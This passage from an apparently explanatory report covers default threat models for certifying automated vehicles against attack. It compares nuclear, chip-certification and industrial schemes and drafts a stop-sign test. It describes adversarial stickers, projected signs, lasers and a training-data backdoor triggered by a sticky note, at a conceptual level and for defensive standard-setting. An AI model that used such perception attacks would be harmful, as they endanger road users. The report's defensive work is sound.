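The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its critics disagree about how this affects security. In *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, the NRC's chairman argues that the existing rules reflect the threats and technologies of the past. Lyman thinks the improvements made after 2001 have been almost completely undone. He may be overstating the loss, since the proposal still requires plants to detect, assess, intercept and neutralise attackers. But he is right to look beyond the description of the attackers, because a regulator can leave that description unchanged and still reduce the evidence that anyone could stop them.

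Another part of the proposal would suit driving well. A plant would analyse whether the assumed attackers could cause a release of radiation above a set dose by destroying any combination of equipment. If they couldn't, even without guards or operators stepping in, the plant would be exempt from most of the physical security rules for reactors. If preventing the release depended on guards or operators, the plant would have to show that they will act when needed. A shuttle resembles the plant that needs no guards if it has a complete list of stop signs and obeys them whatever its camera detects. If it depends on a remote operator to notice a missed sign, its developer would have to prove that the operator notices in time.

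### Chips that must resist a thief

The Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, define the attacker for a class of product instead of a kind of site. A protection profile lists the threats to that class, the assumptions about its surroundings and the security requirements that products must meet. A government, a group of customers or the manufacturers can write one. Each manufacturer then writes a security target, which explains how its product meets the profile. An independent laboratory attacks the product, and a national certification body checks the laboratory's work.

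The Security IC Platform Protection Profile of 2014, which covers the chips in bank cards and passports, derives security requirements from specific threats. Four chip makers wrote it, and Germany's federal office for information security certified it. One threat is that an attacker puts the chip under environmental stress, for instance by disturbing its power supply, to make it malfunction and switch off a protection. The resulting objective is that the chip must either work correctly or not work at all. To meet this objective, the chip must tolerate disturbances within its normal operating range and enter a secure state when conditions exceed that range.

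The manufacturer decides how to do this, perhaps with sensors that detect an abnormal voltage. The laboratory then tries to defeat the sensors with voltage pulses, lasers or anything else it thinks might work. One of the profile's assumptions is that whoever writes the card's software will handle secret data properly, so the laboratory doesn't blame the chip for bad software.

The profile also sets a level of vulnerability analysis, which determines how hard the laboratory tries to break the product. Each level corresponds to an attacker, described in the Common Criteria by the same attack-potential points that a TARA can use.

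| Level | Attacker the product must resist | Fewest points a successful attack may score |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | 10 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-basic | 14 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | 20 |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | 25 |

These values are for IT products in general. The chip profile requires AVA_VAN.5, for which chip laboratories use a version of the scale with higher thresholds. On the general scale, the shuttle's camera would fail at every level because the outsider's sticker attack on the stop sign rates only 8 points. A supplier required to meet a target of medium feasibility, which begins at 14 points, would be aiming for roughly AVA_VAN.3. The scale is nearly the same in both fields, but in a TARA the manufacturer's own analyst can assign the points without trying the attack, while a Common Criteria laboratory tries it first.

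The profile is rarely revised, and the previous edition dates from 2007, seven years before this one. Because attacks change faster than that, a European working group of laboratories, chip makers, card issuers and certification bodies maintains separate guidance on attack methods and how to rate them. A laboratory can therefore use a new laser technique without waiting for a new profile. This also avoids the main weakness of a published test, since the manufacturer knows how strong the attacker is but not exactly what the laboratory will try.

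A security certificate can mislead buyers when it assumes a weaker opponent than the system will face. Microsoft's Windows 2000 was certified in 2002 under a profile that assumed a well-managed, non-hostile community of users and only casual or accidental attempts to break in. The certificate was accurate for those conditions but of little use for a computer on the open internet, and customers could easily take it for proof of strong security. A shuttle maker could mislead a city in the same way with a certificate that assumes the shuttle runs on a fenced campus.

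The other failure occurred even though the evaluations assumed a strong attacker. In 2024 Thomas Roche, of the security company NinjaLab, showed that he could extract a secret key from certified Infineon chips by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the two highest levels. Specifying a capable attacker doesn't guarantee that a laboratory will find every flaw such an attacker could.

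Governments are also cautious about relying on foreign laboratories. Under the worldwide recognition agreement, they generally accept one another's certificates only up to AVA_VAN.2, unless the countries developed the profile jointly. European countries accept higher levels from one another. By contrast, the UN mutual recognition system would have countries accept a whole ADS approval without a common description of the attacker.

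### A fixed attacker already in lorries

EU vehicle law already uses the Common Criteria for one device, the tachograph, which records how long a lorry driver has been at the wheel. Some drivers and hauliers want to falsify that record. A well-known method is to put a magnet on the gearbox sensor, which Annex 5 of UN Regulation No. 155 mentions. The EU's 2016 rules for smart tachographs require the main components to hold a Common Criteria certificate at AVA_VAN.5 before type approval.

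So a regulator can specify the attacker within type approval. The tachograph is a much easier case than the shuttle, however, because it is a small device with a few known interfaces, and its attackers have an obvious motive and have been caught many times.

Some engineers want to extend certification to other vehicle components. *The New Era for Automotive Cybersecurity* (Mazzara and Rawlings, 2026) describes a period when each company used a TARA to justify its security concept, "or lack thereof", and every project needed a new one. Mazzara and Rawlings propose that vehicle makers use SESIP, an evaluation method for connected devices, so that a component could keep its certificate when used in another vehicle. They also expect approval authorities to reject fewer laboratory reports. They are presenting work by the groups behind the scheme, so these are hopes more than results. The scheme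 covers secure chips and similar components, which can protect the shuttle's encryption keys but can't detect a sticker on a sign.

### Factories that choose their own level

IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, defines four attackers but doesn't assign one to any particular factory.

| Security level | Attacker's means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
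|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None intended, since the violation is casual or accidental | – | – | – |
| 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control | Moderate |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control | High |

The owner of the plant divides it into zones, assesses the risk to each and sets a target level for each. A chemical works might want level 3 for the controller that shuts down a reactor and level 1 for the canteen's heating. Suppliers state which level their products can reach, and the owner then compares each zone's target with the level the installed system achieves.

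Each level has a list of required functions. At level 1 a system must identify and authenticate its human users, and at level 2 it must identify each one uniquely. Level 3 adds a second proof of identity, such as a code from a separate device, for anyone connecting from an untrusted network, and level 4 requires this second proof on every network. A buyer can check for these functions without hiring someone to attack the product, which makes the scheme practical for thousands of ordinary products.

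Passing a checklist doesn't show that a sophisticated attacker would fail, and nobody has an equivalent list for a camera. Engineers broadly agree that a second proof of identity makes an account harder to steal, but a defence against one sticker design may do nothing against the next. The definitions of the levels are also loose. Someone who prints stickers from published methods has low resources and perhaps low motivation, which suggests level 2, but computing the stickers takes specialist software, which suggests level 3.

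Letting the owner choose the level makes more sense in a factory than on the road. A factory owner who sets it too low loses production, although neighbours may suffer as well. The cyclist at the junction bears much of the risk if the shuttle's operator sets it too low, but had no part in the decision.

### Drivers who mean no harm

In driving, the standard IEEE 2846 formalises the assumptions behind an ADS's safety-related decisions, including what other road users can reasonably be expected to do, according to *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026). A working group of the engineering association IEEE wrote the standard, and the first edition appeared in 2022.

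The standard lists the quantities an ADS needs to make assumptions about, including how fast another road user may travel, how hard it may accelerate or brake, how quickly it may move sideways or turn, and how long it takes to respond. It doesn't set their values, which depend on the place and the kind of road user. The manufacturer has to choose the values unless a regulator does, and can use traffic data to defend its choice.

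A simple case shows why a missing value matters. Suppose the shuttle follows a car, and both travel at 10 metres per second. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model that Mobileye researchers published in 2017, gives the smallest safe gap as

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the shuttle's speed, t is its response time, a is the most it might accelerate before responding, and b is its braking rate. The speed of the car ahead is u, and B is the hardest that car might brake. If t is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 metres per second squared and b is 4 metres per second squared, the gap depends on the value the manufacturer assumes for B.

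| Hardest braking assumed for the car ahead | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 12.0 m |
| 8 m/s² | 14.1 m |
| 10 m/s² | 15.4 m |
| The car stops instantly | 20.4 m |

Two manufacturers could both follow IEEE 2846 and leave gaps that differ by more than three metres. The last row, though, gives a limit that no driver can exceed. Tyre grip limits someone who brakes on purpose to make the shuttle crash just as it limits any other driver, so a gap of 20.4 metres would also be enough for deliberate braking.

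Most attacks have no such limit, since the number of patterns that fit on a sticker is practically unlimited. Ordinary drivers are also predictable because they want to get home, and those who brake too hard risk being hit. An engineer can record a million of them and set a bound on braking that very few exceed, but an attacker who reads the bound can deliberately exceed it. Even in traffic, the bound doesn't protect against someone who deliberately swerves into the gap.

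Regulators have set values for some of this behaviour. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the system to avoid hitting a slower car that cuts in if, among other conditions, the time to collision is more than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. At a difference of 10 metres per second, this is about 1.2 seconds. The requirement doesn't cover a driver who cuts in later than that, whether by mistake or on purpose. Manufacturers and authorities can therefore work with a fixed minimum for other people's behaviour, including an explicit point at which the vehicle's duty to avoid the collision ends.

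### Medical devices and aircraft

The US Food and Drug Administration leaves most of the threat model to the company that makes a medical device, but is much more specific about networks. In its guidance on cybersecurity in submissions for approval, issued in 2023 and revised since, the agency asks for a threat model covering the whole system, from the supply chain to disposal. It recommends that companies treat hospital networks as hostile and assume that an adversary controls the network and can alter, drop and replay messages.

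That sentence specifies what the attacker can reach and change, but not the attacker's budget or skill. It leaves an infusion pump maker little room to argue that the hospital's firewall will keep everyone out. The guidance isn't binding, but a company that takes another approach would have to explain it to a reviewer who knows the recommendation. A comparable recommendation for driving might be that manufacturers should assume a stranger can alter any surface the camera can see.

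In aviation, the company applying for certification writes the threat model. DO-326A, known in Europe as ED-202A, sets out a process for showing that an aircraft is secure, and companion documents cover methods and maintenance. The applicant describes the aircraft's surroundings, identifies threats, and rates them using the severity of consequences from its safety assessment. The regulator then reviews the result. This process resembles the TARA and leaves the applicant the same room to make a convenient assumption about the attacker.

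The aviation documents cover unauthorised electronic interaction, such as malware or forged data, but exclude physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. Aircraft spend much of their time behind airport fences or in the air, and other rules cover who may approach them. A driving standard with the same scope would exclude the sticker and probably the laser.

### When a fixed opponent works

Describing an attacker requires enough knowledge of real ones. The NRC relied on intelligence about terrorists in other countries, while chip laboratories mostly rely on what they and other researchers have managed to break. Automated driving is closer to the chip case, because the experiments on production cars already provide a basis for setting the attacker's minimum capability.

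The products also need to be similar in the relevant respect. Bank cards all do much the same job, so one profile can cover them. Nuclear sites differ, so the NRC specifies the same attackers for all of them and lets each site plan its own defence. The shuttle and a city-wide robotaxi also differ, but both have to cope with the same stickers, so they could share an attacker and use different defences. Differences in their surroundings are harder to handle, and the choice of attacker would have to depend on the operational design domain.

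A limit on the attacker is easier to accept if somebody else deals with the attacks beyond it. The US government takes responsibility for attacks by aircraft and foreign armies, at least in principle. Similarly, the road authority deals with a sawn-off stop sign, but nobody has the job of looking for stickers, so in driving somebody else deals only with attacks that are obvious to a passer-by.

Independent attackers are probably what automated driving lacks most. The mock assaults exposed weaknesses at almost half the nuclear plants tested, and chip makers can't certify their own chips. Approval authorities already use outside test organisations, but those would need people who can design stickers that defeat a particular defence. Hamon and Junklewitz's difficulties suggest that such people are scarce. But a test track and a printer cost far less than staging an armed assault, so authorities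 could build the skill faster than the nuclear regulator did.

The description must also keep pace with attacks. The NRC took 19 months to respond to the September 11 attacks, and sticker methods can change faster than that. Chip laboratories update their methods separately from the profile, which would suit driving better. But banks replace their cards every few years, while a vehicle may be on the road for more than a decade. Specifying a stronger attacker in next year's standard would not protect shuttles already in service unless their manufacturers also had to retest them and update their software.

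The nuclear industry's secrecy is a poor model for a driving standard. The NRC had to inform only 65 sites in 2006 and could control who saw the details. A driving standard would have to reach manufacturers, camera suppliers and test organisations in dozens of countries, and its contents would leak. Anyone can read which attacker the chip profile assumes, but the profile still works because only the laboratory knows which attacks it will try next. An approval authority could similarly publish the attacker's access, equipment and number of designs, but keep secret which stickers it will put on the sign.

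## Writing a default threat model for automated driving

A standards body has to write down the attacker's access, equipment and number of designs before an authority can publish them. The list has eleven fields, from the driving function under attack to the grounds on which a manufacturer may depart from the default. A German project and a French project have each filled in some of these fields.

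### What two projects wrote down

*Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility* (2023) proposes 50 requirements for auditing AI in vehicles. Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, who wrote it, work for the supplier ZF, the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Requirement 7 limits how far performance may fall in the worst case. For each requirement, the auditor chooses and justifies the parameters, describes the test, and gives a pass or fail verdict.

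They tried this on a network that sorts pictures of German traffic signs into 43 types. To pass, the network needed an accuracy above 90% in the worst case, which they took to be heavy rain. It failed, classifying 79% of 2,580 pictures correctly in simulated rain. Under a white-box attack that altered the pixels, its accuracy was 21%.

The proposal specifies the steps of an audit but not the attacker. Rain and an attack both qualify as worst cases, and with a pass mark of 75% this network would have passed in the rain and failed under attack. The size of the attack is also ambiguous, because the paper gives a budget of 0.3 without naming a norm. If 0.3 is the most any colour value may change, on a scale from 0 to 1, it is more than nine times the limit RobustBench sets for small photographs. If it is an L2 norm, it is smaller than RobustBench's limit of 0.5.

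The pictures also showed only the sign, so the test did not cover the detector, which in a vehicle has to find the sign before a classifier can identify it. The test would therefore miss an attack that uses a sticker to hide a sign from the detector. Alagarswamy and colleagues present their parameters as examples for domain experts to replace, and they consider physical attacks more important to test than the digital attack they used.

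PRISSMA, a French research project on automated transport that ran from 2021 to 2024, began by defining the attackers. In *Report on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems*, Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues define seven by the interfaces they can reach and the access rights they hold. Three attack remotely, by radio, with rogue communication equipment or over the internet. Three more are a rogue user, a rogue administrator and someone on the vehicle's internal network. The seventh stands at the roadside and changes what the sensors observe, for instance by painting signs or blinding a sensor.

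For each pairing of an attacker with something worth protecting, they decided whether PRISSMA should test the defence, audit it, or leave it out. They considered the attack's impact and feasibility, and how hard the defence would be to assess. A laboratory can examine a single communication unit in detail, for example, but not a control centre with hundreds of computers. They call the sorting "rather empirical" and give no formulas.

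A threat model that names a roadside attacker clearly covers altered signs, which UN Regulation No. 155 leaves open to argument. But "roadside attacker" describes both the one-shot attacker and the persistent attacker from the first example. Cassou-Mounat and colleagues note that each attacker position requires different equipment and knowledge, but they don't specify how much, or how many attempts the attacker gets.

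The German BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* calls the 2022 results behind the 50 requirements a first step towards a technical guideline. According to B2B Cyber Security, a follow-up project was to develop concrete test criteria. In January 2025, BSI submitted its *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025) to the UN working party GRVA. The agenda in GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* lists the document under an exchange of views on AI, not as a proposal for a rule.

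*On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility* (2026) derives from the EU AI Act a requirement for "standardized adversarial testing protocols" in transport. Somebody still has to write such a protocol, and it would have to contain the fields below.

### The attacker and the setting

A standards body could name "stopping at stop signs" as the function, which is better than a broader or narrower choice because it ends in something the vehicle does. A broad function such as "perception" would cover attacks nobody has thought of yet, but no engineer can test it as a whole. A narrow one such as "classifying signs" is easy to test but omits the detector, as the German trial did. The operational design domain belongs in the same field as the function. One simulated attack made a vehicle run a stop sign at 10 mph but not at higher speeds, so a manufacturer that could choose the speed could avoid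 the failure without fixing it.

The attacker's goal determines which outcomes count as failures. In *SoK*, Shen and colleagues list attacks that aim to cause collisions or stop-sign violations, and others that hinder a journey or force a handover to a human operator. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* recommends auditing both targeted attacks, which produce a particular wrong answer, and untargeted ones, which succeed with any wrong answer. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out and transfer less well to unfamiliar models.

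Any error in reading the stop sign could be enough for an attacker targeting the shuttle, although a shuttle that reads "yield" will at least slow down. BSI gives a worse example, in which the stop sign is read as a 100 km/h speed limit. A standard that mentioned only "misclassification" would let a manufacturer ignore the runs in which the camera detected no sign at all.

The field on knowledge has to separate what the attacker knows from what the tester knows. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* expects real attackers to have only black-box access, because the software is proprietary, unless there is a leak. It still recommends giving a trustworthy, independent auditor confidential white-box access to study the worst case. Such an auditor can find weaknesses that an outsider might need months to discover, but this doesn't prove that an outsider would find them. Unless the standard specifies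 which failures count, the manufacturer will dismiss every adversarial sticker that the auditor designed with inside knowledge.

The best measure of an attacker's access depends on the attack. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) rates camera attacks on the criteria of ISO/SAE 21434 and defines the window of opportunity as the distance between the attacker's system and the victim. That definition suits a laser, but a sticker works after the attacker has left, so the attacker's time at the sign and number of visits matter more. Without those numbers, analysts will continue to rate the opportunity at the same junction anywhere from "unlimited" to "difficult".

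A threat model can specify the attacker's equipment as a sum of money, a list of items or a category. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* uses four categories, from standard equipment to multiple bespoke devices. Categories go out of date more slowly than prices, but two laboratories could disagree about whether a projector is "standard". A list is easier to check, and a spending limit restricts how many of each item the attacker can buy.

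Researchers usually define the physical limits with a norm, but *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* finds no scientific consensus on a norm-based threat model for autonomous cars. A limit on the altered area is simple to measure but doesn't guarantee that people can still read the sign. A reading test alone would allow an attacker to repaint nearly the whole sign, so a standard needs both limits.

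The number of attackers and the number of vehicles both matter. Two people can alter a sign and blind a sensor at the same moment, and even a lone attacker can fool every shuttle that runs the same software with one sticker. A manufacturer that rates only the harm to a single shuttle will therefore underestimate the total harm by a factor equal to the size of its fleet.

### The test and its boundaries

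The test method could be a fixed set of published stickers, a fixed procedure with secret stickers, or whatever a laboratory thinks will work. Published stickers give comparable results but encourage manufacturers to prepare for them. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, announces its procedures in advance, and manufacturers develop cars with the expected results in mind. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* warns that engineers can tune a system to react to standard test dummies but not to real pedestrians in different clothes.

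Tests that let the attacker choose any method are the most realistic, but their results depend on who runs them and for how long. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* recommends recording how the auditor balanced running time against the chance of finding a weakness. For an approval test, a fixed procedure with secret attack designs seems the best compromise. The standard needs to specify the test in detail, because three runs past one sticker would satisfy a requirement for "adversarial testing" alone.

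The acceptance criterion should count missed stops, since the share of misread frames predicts them poorly. It also has to specify how many missed stops are allowed in the test. Requiring 300 approaches without a missed stop limits the failure rate to 1% with 95% confidence, but would reject a good shuttle that fails once in a thousand approaches about 26% of the time. Allowing one failure in about 470 approaches sets the same limit with the same confidence and reduces the chance of rejecting that shuttle to about 8%. Manufacturers would probably accept the extra driving.

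Every limit on the attacker excludes some attacks, and the standard should list these exclusions. Otherwise a manufacturer whose shuttle fails can argue that the sticker was vandalism and therefore outside the test. The standard should also give a reason for each exclusion, which may be that the attack is unlikely, that testing it costs too much, or that another body deals with it. The dispute over the US nuclear regulator's list of weapons shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge an exclusion when no reason is given.

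Finally, the standard has to state when a manufacturer may depart from the default threat model. Narrow grounds keep vehicles comparable but may force a company to run a pointless test, while broad grounds such as "where appropriate" effectively bring back case-by-case threat models. The most useful restriction is that a departure should rest on test results or on a fixed feature of the vehicle or its route, and never only on the claim that the software is secret.

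### The stop sign, filled in

All the numbers in this draft are illustrative.

| Field | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| Function and operational design domain | Stopping at stop signs with no supervising driver, on public roads, at up to 30 km/h, by day and night, in dry weather or light rain |
| Goal and harm | The vehicle enters the junction without stopping and may hit someone crossing |
| Knowledge | Published methods, public detection models and whatever a person can learn by watching the vehicle |
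| Access and time on site | The face of one sign, for 10 minutes per visit, on up to 12 visits |
| Equipment and budget | An ordinary computer, colour printer, tape, paint and ladder, for up to €1,000 |
| Physical limits | Changes to at most 20% of the sign's face; 19 of 20 drivers can still identify it from 40 metres |
| Attackers and vehicles | One person and one altered sign, with every vehicle that shares the software as a target |
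| Test method | 12 secret designs (four crude, four from published methods, four built for this vehicle's defences), with 10 approaches each, then 300 with the most effective |
| Acceptance criterion | The vehicle stops before the line in all 300 approaches, and the same software meets the usual criterion for unaltered signs |
| Exclusions | Removing, turning or covering the sign; projectors and lasers; access to the vehicle, its software or its training data |
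| Grounds for departure | Test results, or a fixed feature of the vehicle or route that makes the attack harmless |

The strict criterion of 300 clean approaches keeps the example simple. The draft includes crude designs because real attackers may prefer them, as the phishing study suggests. Designs tailored to the vehicle's defences don't require inside knowledge, because an outsider can measure, for example, a car's memory for signs, as Wang and colleagues did.

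The test takes 120 approaches to compare the designs and 300 for the final run. At three minutes each, the 420 approaches take 21 hours. The tester also has to clear the vehicle's memory or move the sign between approaches. Otherwise, a shuttle that detected the sign once could stop at the same place for the rest of the day, regardless of the sticker.

Ten approaches per design are enough to identify a sticker that usually works, but they will probably miss one that works only occasionally. A design that succeeds one time in 20 has a 60% chance of failing in all ten, and the final 300 approaches might then use the wrong sticker. Detecting such a design with 95% confidence takes 59 approaches, or 708 for all twelve designs. Simulation can help choose which designs to test more.

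If the hospital shuttle relies on a stored list of stop signs, its manufacturer has a good case for departing from the default. The authority could then replace the sticker test with a test of that list. It would also need to know what the shuttle does when the city puts up a stop sign that isn't on the list yet.

### What the draft misses

The table compares the draft with attacks that researchers have published or that BSI describes.

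| Attack | Covered? | What widening the draft would require |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers that hid a stop sign from a production car | Yes | Nothing |
| A printed pattern that the camera takes for a stop sign | No, the goal is different | Another 420 approaches |
| A sign projected onto a wall or shown on an electronic billboard | No, the draft excludes projectors and other surfaces | Another 420 approaches, with a projector and a screen |
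| A misleading placard | No, the attacker may alter only the sign | Another 420 approaches, for vehicles whose model reads text |
| Sunlight from a mirror or flickering diodes | No, the equipment isn't on the list | Optical equipment and control over the light |
| Laser pulses aimed at a LiDAR | No, the draft excludes lasers | A separate form and a specialised laboratory |
| A sticky note that triggers a backdoor | Only by luck | An examination of the model and its training data |
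| An attacker already inside the software | No, the draft excludes this access | Security tests of the vehicle's computers |

False signs should be added first, because a vehicle's memory for signs may make them easier to exploit than hidden signs. BSI adds that optical sensors identify a projected sign just as they would a metal one, and that the AI has to use context to tell them apart. Because a person would also stop for a convincing stop sign, a fair test would use patterns that drivers don't take for a real sign, or put signs where no driver would obey them.

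The sticky note is harder to test for. In BSI's example, an attacker has added mislabelled pictures of signs with a yellow note on them to the training data, so that the same note on a real sign later causes an error. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to choose it. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* recommends auditing every production model for backdoors with several different methods, because detecting them reliably is still an open research problem. A default threat model for roadside attacks can refer to such an audit but can't replace it.

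Excluding software access also leaves out serious attacks. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) assumes an attacker who has already broken in, knows the perception model completely and can alter the data passing between sensors, models and controls. This threat model is clear, and a vehicle that passed every sticker test could still fail against it. But the experiments begin after the break-in, so they give a standards body little help in deciding how likely one is. They also involve vehicles moving at 1 to 2 metres per second. UN Regulation No. 155 already covers unauthorised access to vehicle software, which makes excluding software access easier to defend than excluding projectors.

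If a standards body widened the draft to include printed false signs, projected signs and placards, and applied the 1% limit separately by day, at night and in rain, the test would grow to 5,040 approaches. At three minutes each, that is 252 hours, or more than six working weeks for each vehicle type. Testing each attack only in the conditions that favour it most would reduce this to 84 hours, but engineers would have to identify those conditions correctly.

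### One attacker or several levels

A single default threat model is simple to explain, and a city that buys a shuttle knows what the approval covers. But the same attacker may not suit both a fenced campus and a city centre. Graded levels could address this. The attacker at the lowest level might be a passer-by who has tape and can try three designs. The next level might use the outsider in the draft, and the highest a funded team that has bought the camera, copied its behaviour and can try 50 designs.

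Levels work only if the standard specifies which one applies. If manufacturers choose, as factory owners do under IEC 62443, most will have a reason to choose the lowest. The level should depend on facts that an outsider can check, such as whether a person in the vehicle can correct an error, how many vehicles share the software, and how fast they drive. The shuttle could then qualify for a lower level because the EU limits annual registrations.

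The German proposal, by Alagarswamy and colleagues, uses a different kind of grade. It sorts requirements by automotive safety integrity level, the scale from A to D on which ISO 26262 rates risk. Requirement 7 is "highly recommended" at all four levels, so a driverless shuttle and a display that only shows speed limits to a driver would both have to meet it. But the level doesn't change how strong the attacker is, which would still depend on the auditor's parameters.

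A single level seems better for a first edition, with the authority able to demand more in specified circumstances. The experiments distinguish reasonably well between an outsider with public models and an attacker who knows the software. They don't yet show whether an attacker with 50 designs achieves much more than one with 12, so finer levels would suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

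### One function or the whole vehicle

Alagarswamy and colleagues also compared ten driving functions, and their ratings suggest that one test could not cover them all. They rated attacks on lane keeping and sign recognition as simple, on adaptive cruise control and map-based localisation as complex, and on route planning and the prediction of other road users' behaviour as unrealistic. Such ratings need regular review. For example, *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* cites research in which poisoned data made a navigation system choose worse routes, although nobody had shown this on a real car.

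BSI also seems to be planning separate documents. In conference slides, BSI (2023) proposed guidelines for particular domains and uses, together with modular general ones. It has since also worked on a general framework, the draft A5 audit framework. According to the security consultancy usd, the first published A5 criteria are independent of technology and application. Such general criteria could require a company to have a threat model, but they couldn't specify details such as how much of a stop sign a sticker may cover.

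Dividing the work further could let a camera supplier sell the same evaluated component to several manufacturers. GlobalPlatform's *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026) proposes evaluating one well-defined AI component in a fixed configuration under SESIP, the method for connected devices, and then combining the certificates. The evaluation would cover the model, the processing before and after it, its interfaces and its update mechanism. The slides argue that full Common Criteria certification may be difficult for AI systems that keep changing.

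But certificates for components can't show whether the shuttle stops, because that depends on how the components work together. Functions also share components. Alagarswamy and colleagues explain that one detector typically finds signs, vehicles and pedestrians before specialised classifiers examine them, so an attack on the detector could affect several functions at once.

A standard can divide the fields accordingly. The attacker's knowledge, equipment, budget and time on site could be the same for the whole vehicle, because the same stranger can alter a stop sign or a lane marking. This would prevent a company from assuming a capable attacker for lane keeping and a weaker one for stop signs. Each driving task would have its own sheet for the harm, physical limits, test and acceptance criterion. Manufacturers would have to test the finished vehicle for each task, even if component certificates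 let them skip some of the earlier work.

### Evidence and acceptable risk

Experiments support several entries in the draft. Researchers with public models and a printer have made a production car miss a stop sign, so the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and basic equipment are realistic. The figure of 12 designs has less support, because Wang and colleagues tried only six stop-sign designs on two car models. A standards body could start with 12 but should present the number as provisional.

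Engineers can set the physical limits partly by measurement. They can show altered signs to drivers and count how many identify them, but they can't measure whether 19 out of 20 is the right threshold. A lower threshold would admit stickers that also confuse some people, and the standard would then require the shuttle to outperform those drivers.

The exclusions combine evidence with policy. Lasers can be excluded because they demand more skill than stickers and because the stop-sign function depends mainly on the camera. The lack of a reliable estimate of how often attacks will occur is not a reason to exclude them, since there is no such estimate for stickers either. A regulator, not the engineers who would run the test, should decide whether the public should bear the remaining risk until someone writes a laser test.

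The acceptance criterion depends most on politics. A limit of 1% means that, where someone has put up a working sticker, the shuttle may run the stop sign on one approach in a hundred. Experiments can show whether a shuttle meets that limit but not whether a cyclist should have to accept it. A regulator that preferred 0.1% would need about 3,000 clean approaches for the final run, or 150 hours of driving, for each kind of attack, and would have to decide whether the added safety justifies the cost.

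## Adopting, enforcing and revising a default

The shuttle's manufacturer can ignore a standards body's default threat model until a rule or contract refers to it. The default could go into Annex 5 of UN Regulation No. 155, the interpretation documents that accompany the UN rules, an ISO or SAE standard that regulators cite, or national law.

### Four places for a default

| Place | Who decides | Pace of recent changes | Force |
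|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 5 | The UN working party GRVA agrees a text, then the countries that apply the regulation vote | One year for a small correction | Binding on every manufacturer that seeks approval |
| Interpretation document | GRVA agrees a text, then the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopts it | Ten weeks for an update, more than a year for new guidance | Guidance on how to apply the regulation |
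| ISO or SAE standard | Committees of experts, many of them from industry | More than three and a half years for PAS 8475, still a draft in July 2026 | Voluntary, unless a rule or contract requires it |
| National law | A parliament and its ministries | More than two years in Britain from an Act to a consultation on its safety principles | Binding in one country |

The one-year estimate for amending Annex 5 is based on Supplement 2. On 6 January 2023, the UN working group on cybersecurity proposed correcting an example of spoofed messages. According to UNECE's *UN R155* (2023), the example used "802.11p", an outdated name for a radio link between vehicles, and mentioned platooning (driving in a close convoy), which the group considered a niche use. GRVA adopted the correction that month. In June the countries present approved it by 35 votes to none, and it took effect on 5 January 2024 (GlobalAutoRegs,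 2026). On the same timetable, an amendment on altered signs adopted by GRVA in January 2027 would take effect in about January 2028.

The Council of the EU (2023) had decided the EU's vote in advance. The EU votes on behalf of its member states, so an amendment the EU opposed would have little chance of passing.

The UK's proposals on fleet operators have moved more slowly. The UK first raised the subject in September 2025, in a paper listed in UNECE's *UN R155* (2025), and explained its reasoning in April 2026. Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers, but a company that runs a fleet of shuttles is a customer, so this requirement does not cover it. If someone hacked that company, the shuttles might obey an unauthorised request from its workstation. In a presentation summarised in UNECE's *UN R155* (2026), the UK suggested that manufacturers identify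 such risks and tell operators the minimum security their workstations need. The UK also drafted changes to the tables of threats and mitigations in Annex 5.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group decided at the end of June 2026 that the UK's proposal on remote operation, which appears to be the same one, needed further development. On 3 September it invited members to consider a general refresh of Annex 5 and did not discuss the proposal. So a year after the first version, GRVA still had no text to vote on. The refresh is a good opportunity to add altered road signs, but reopening all 67 examples at once gives countries much more to disagree about.

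Interpretation documents can change faster. In June 2022 the forum adopted a proposal, dated 12 April, to align the document for Regulation No. 155 with the published text of ISO/SAE 21434, according to UNECE's *UN R155* (2022). A year later the forum added the results of workshops where approval authorities had discussed how to implement the regulation. Guidance on a new subject takes longer. Guidance on vehicles modified by another company was in progress at a workshop in January 2026, and the forum will not consider the text until March 2027.

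An ISO or SAE standard could draw on more specialist knowledge than a UN working party has, but a regulator citing one has to decide which edition applies. A rule that names an edition becomes outdated when the committee publishes the next one, while a rule that always refers to the latest edition lets a committee outside government change a legal duty. The forum's UNECE agenda for 2023 includes an item on the general question of referring to private standards in UN rules.

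National law is not obviously quicker. Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, but CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that the government was still consulting on ten draft safety principles until 9 September 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the government had earlier concluded that cyber resilience did not need its own principle. But a country can attach conditions to permission to operate. The Department for Transport's *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework* treats type approval and authorisation as separate steps. A country that has to accept a foreign approval might therefore still apply its own default attacker when deciding whether the shuttle may run without a driver.

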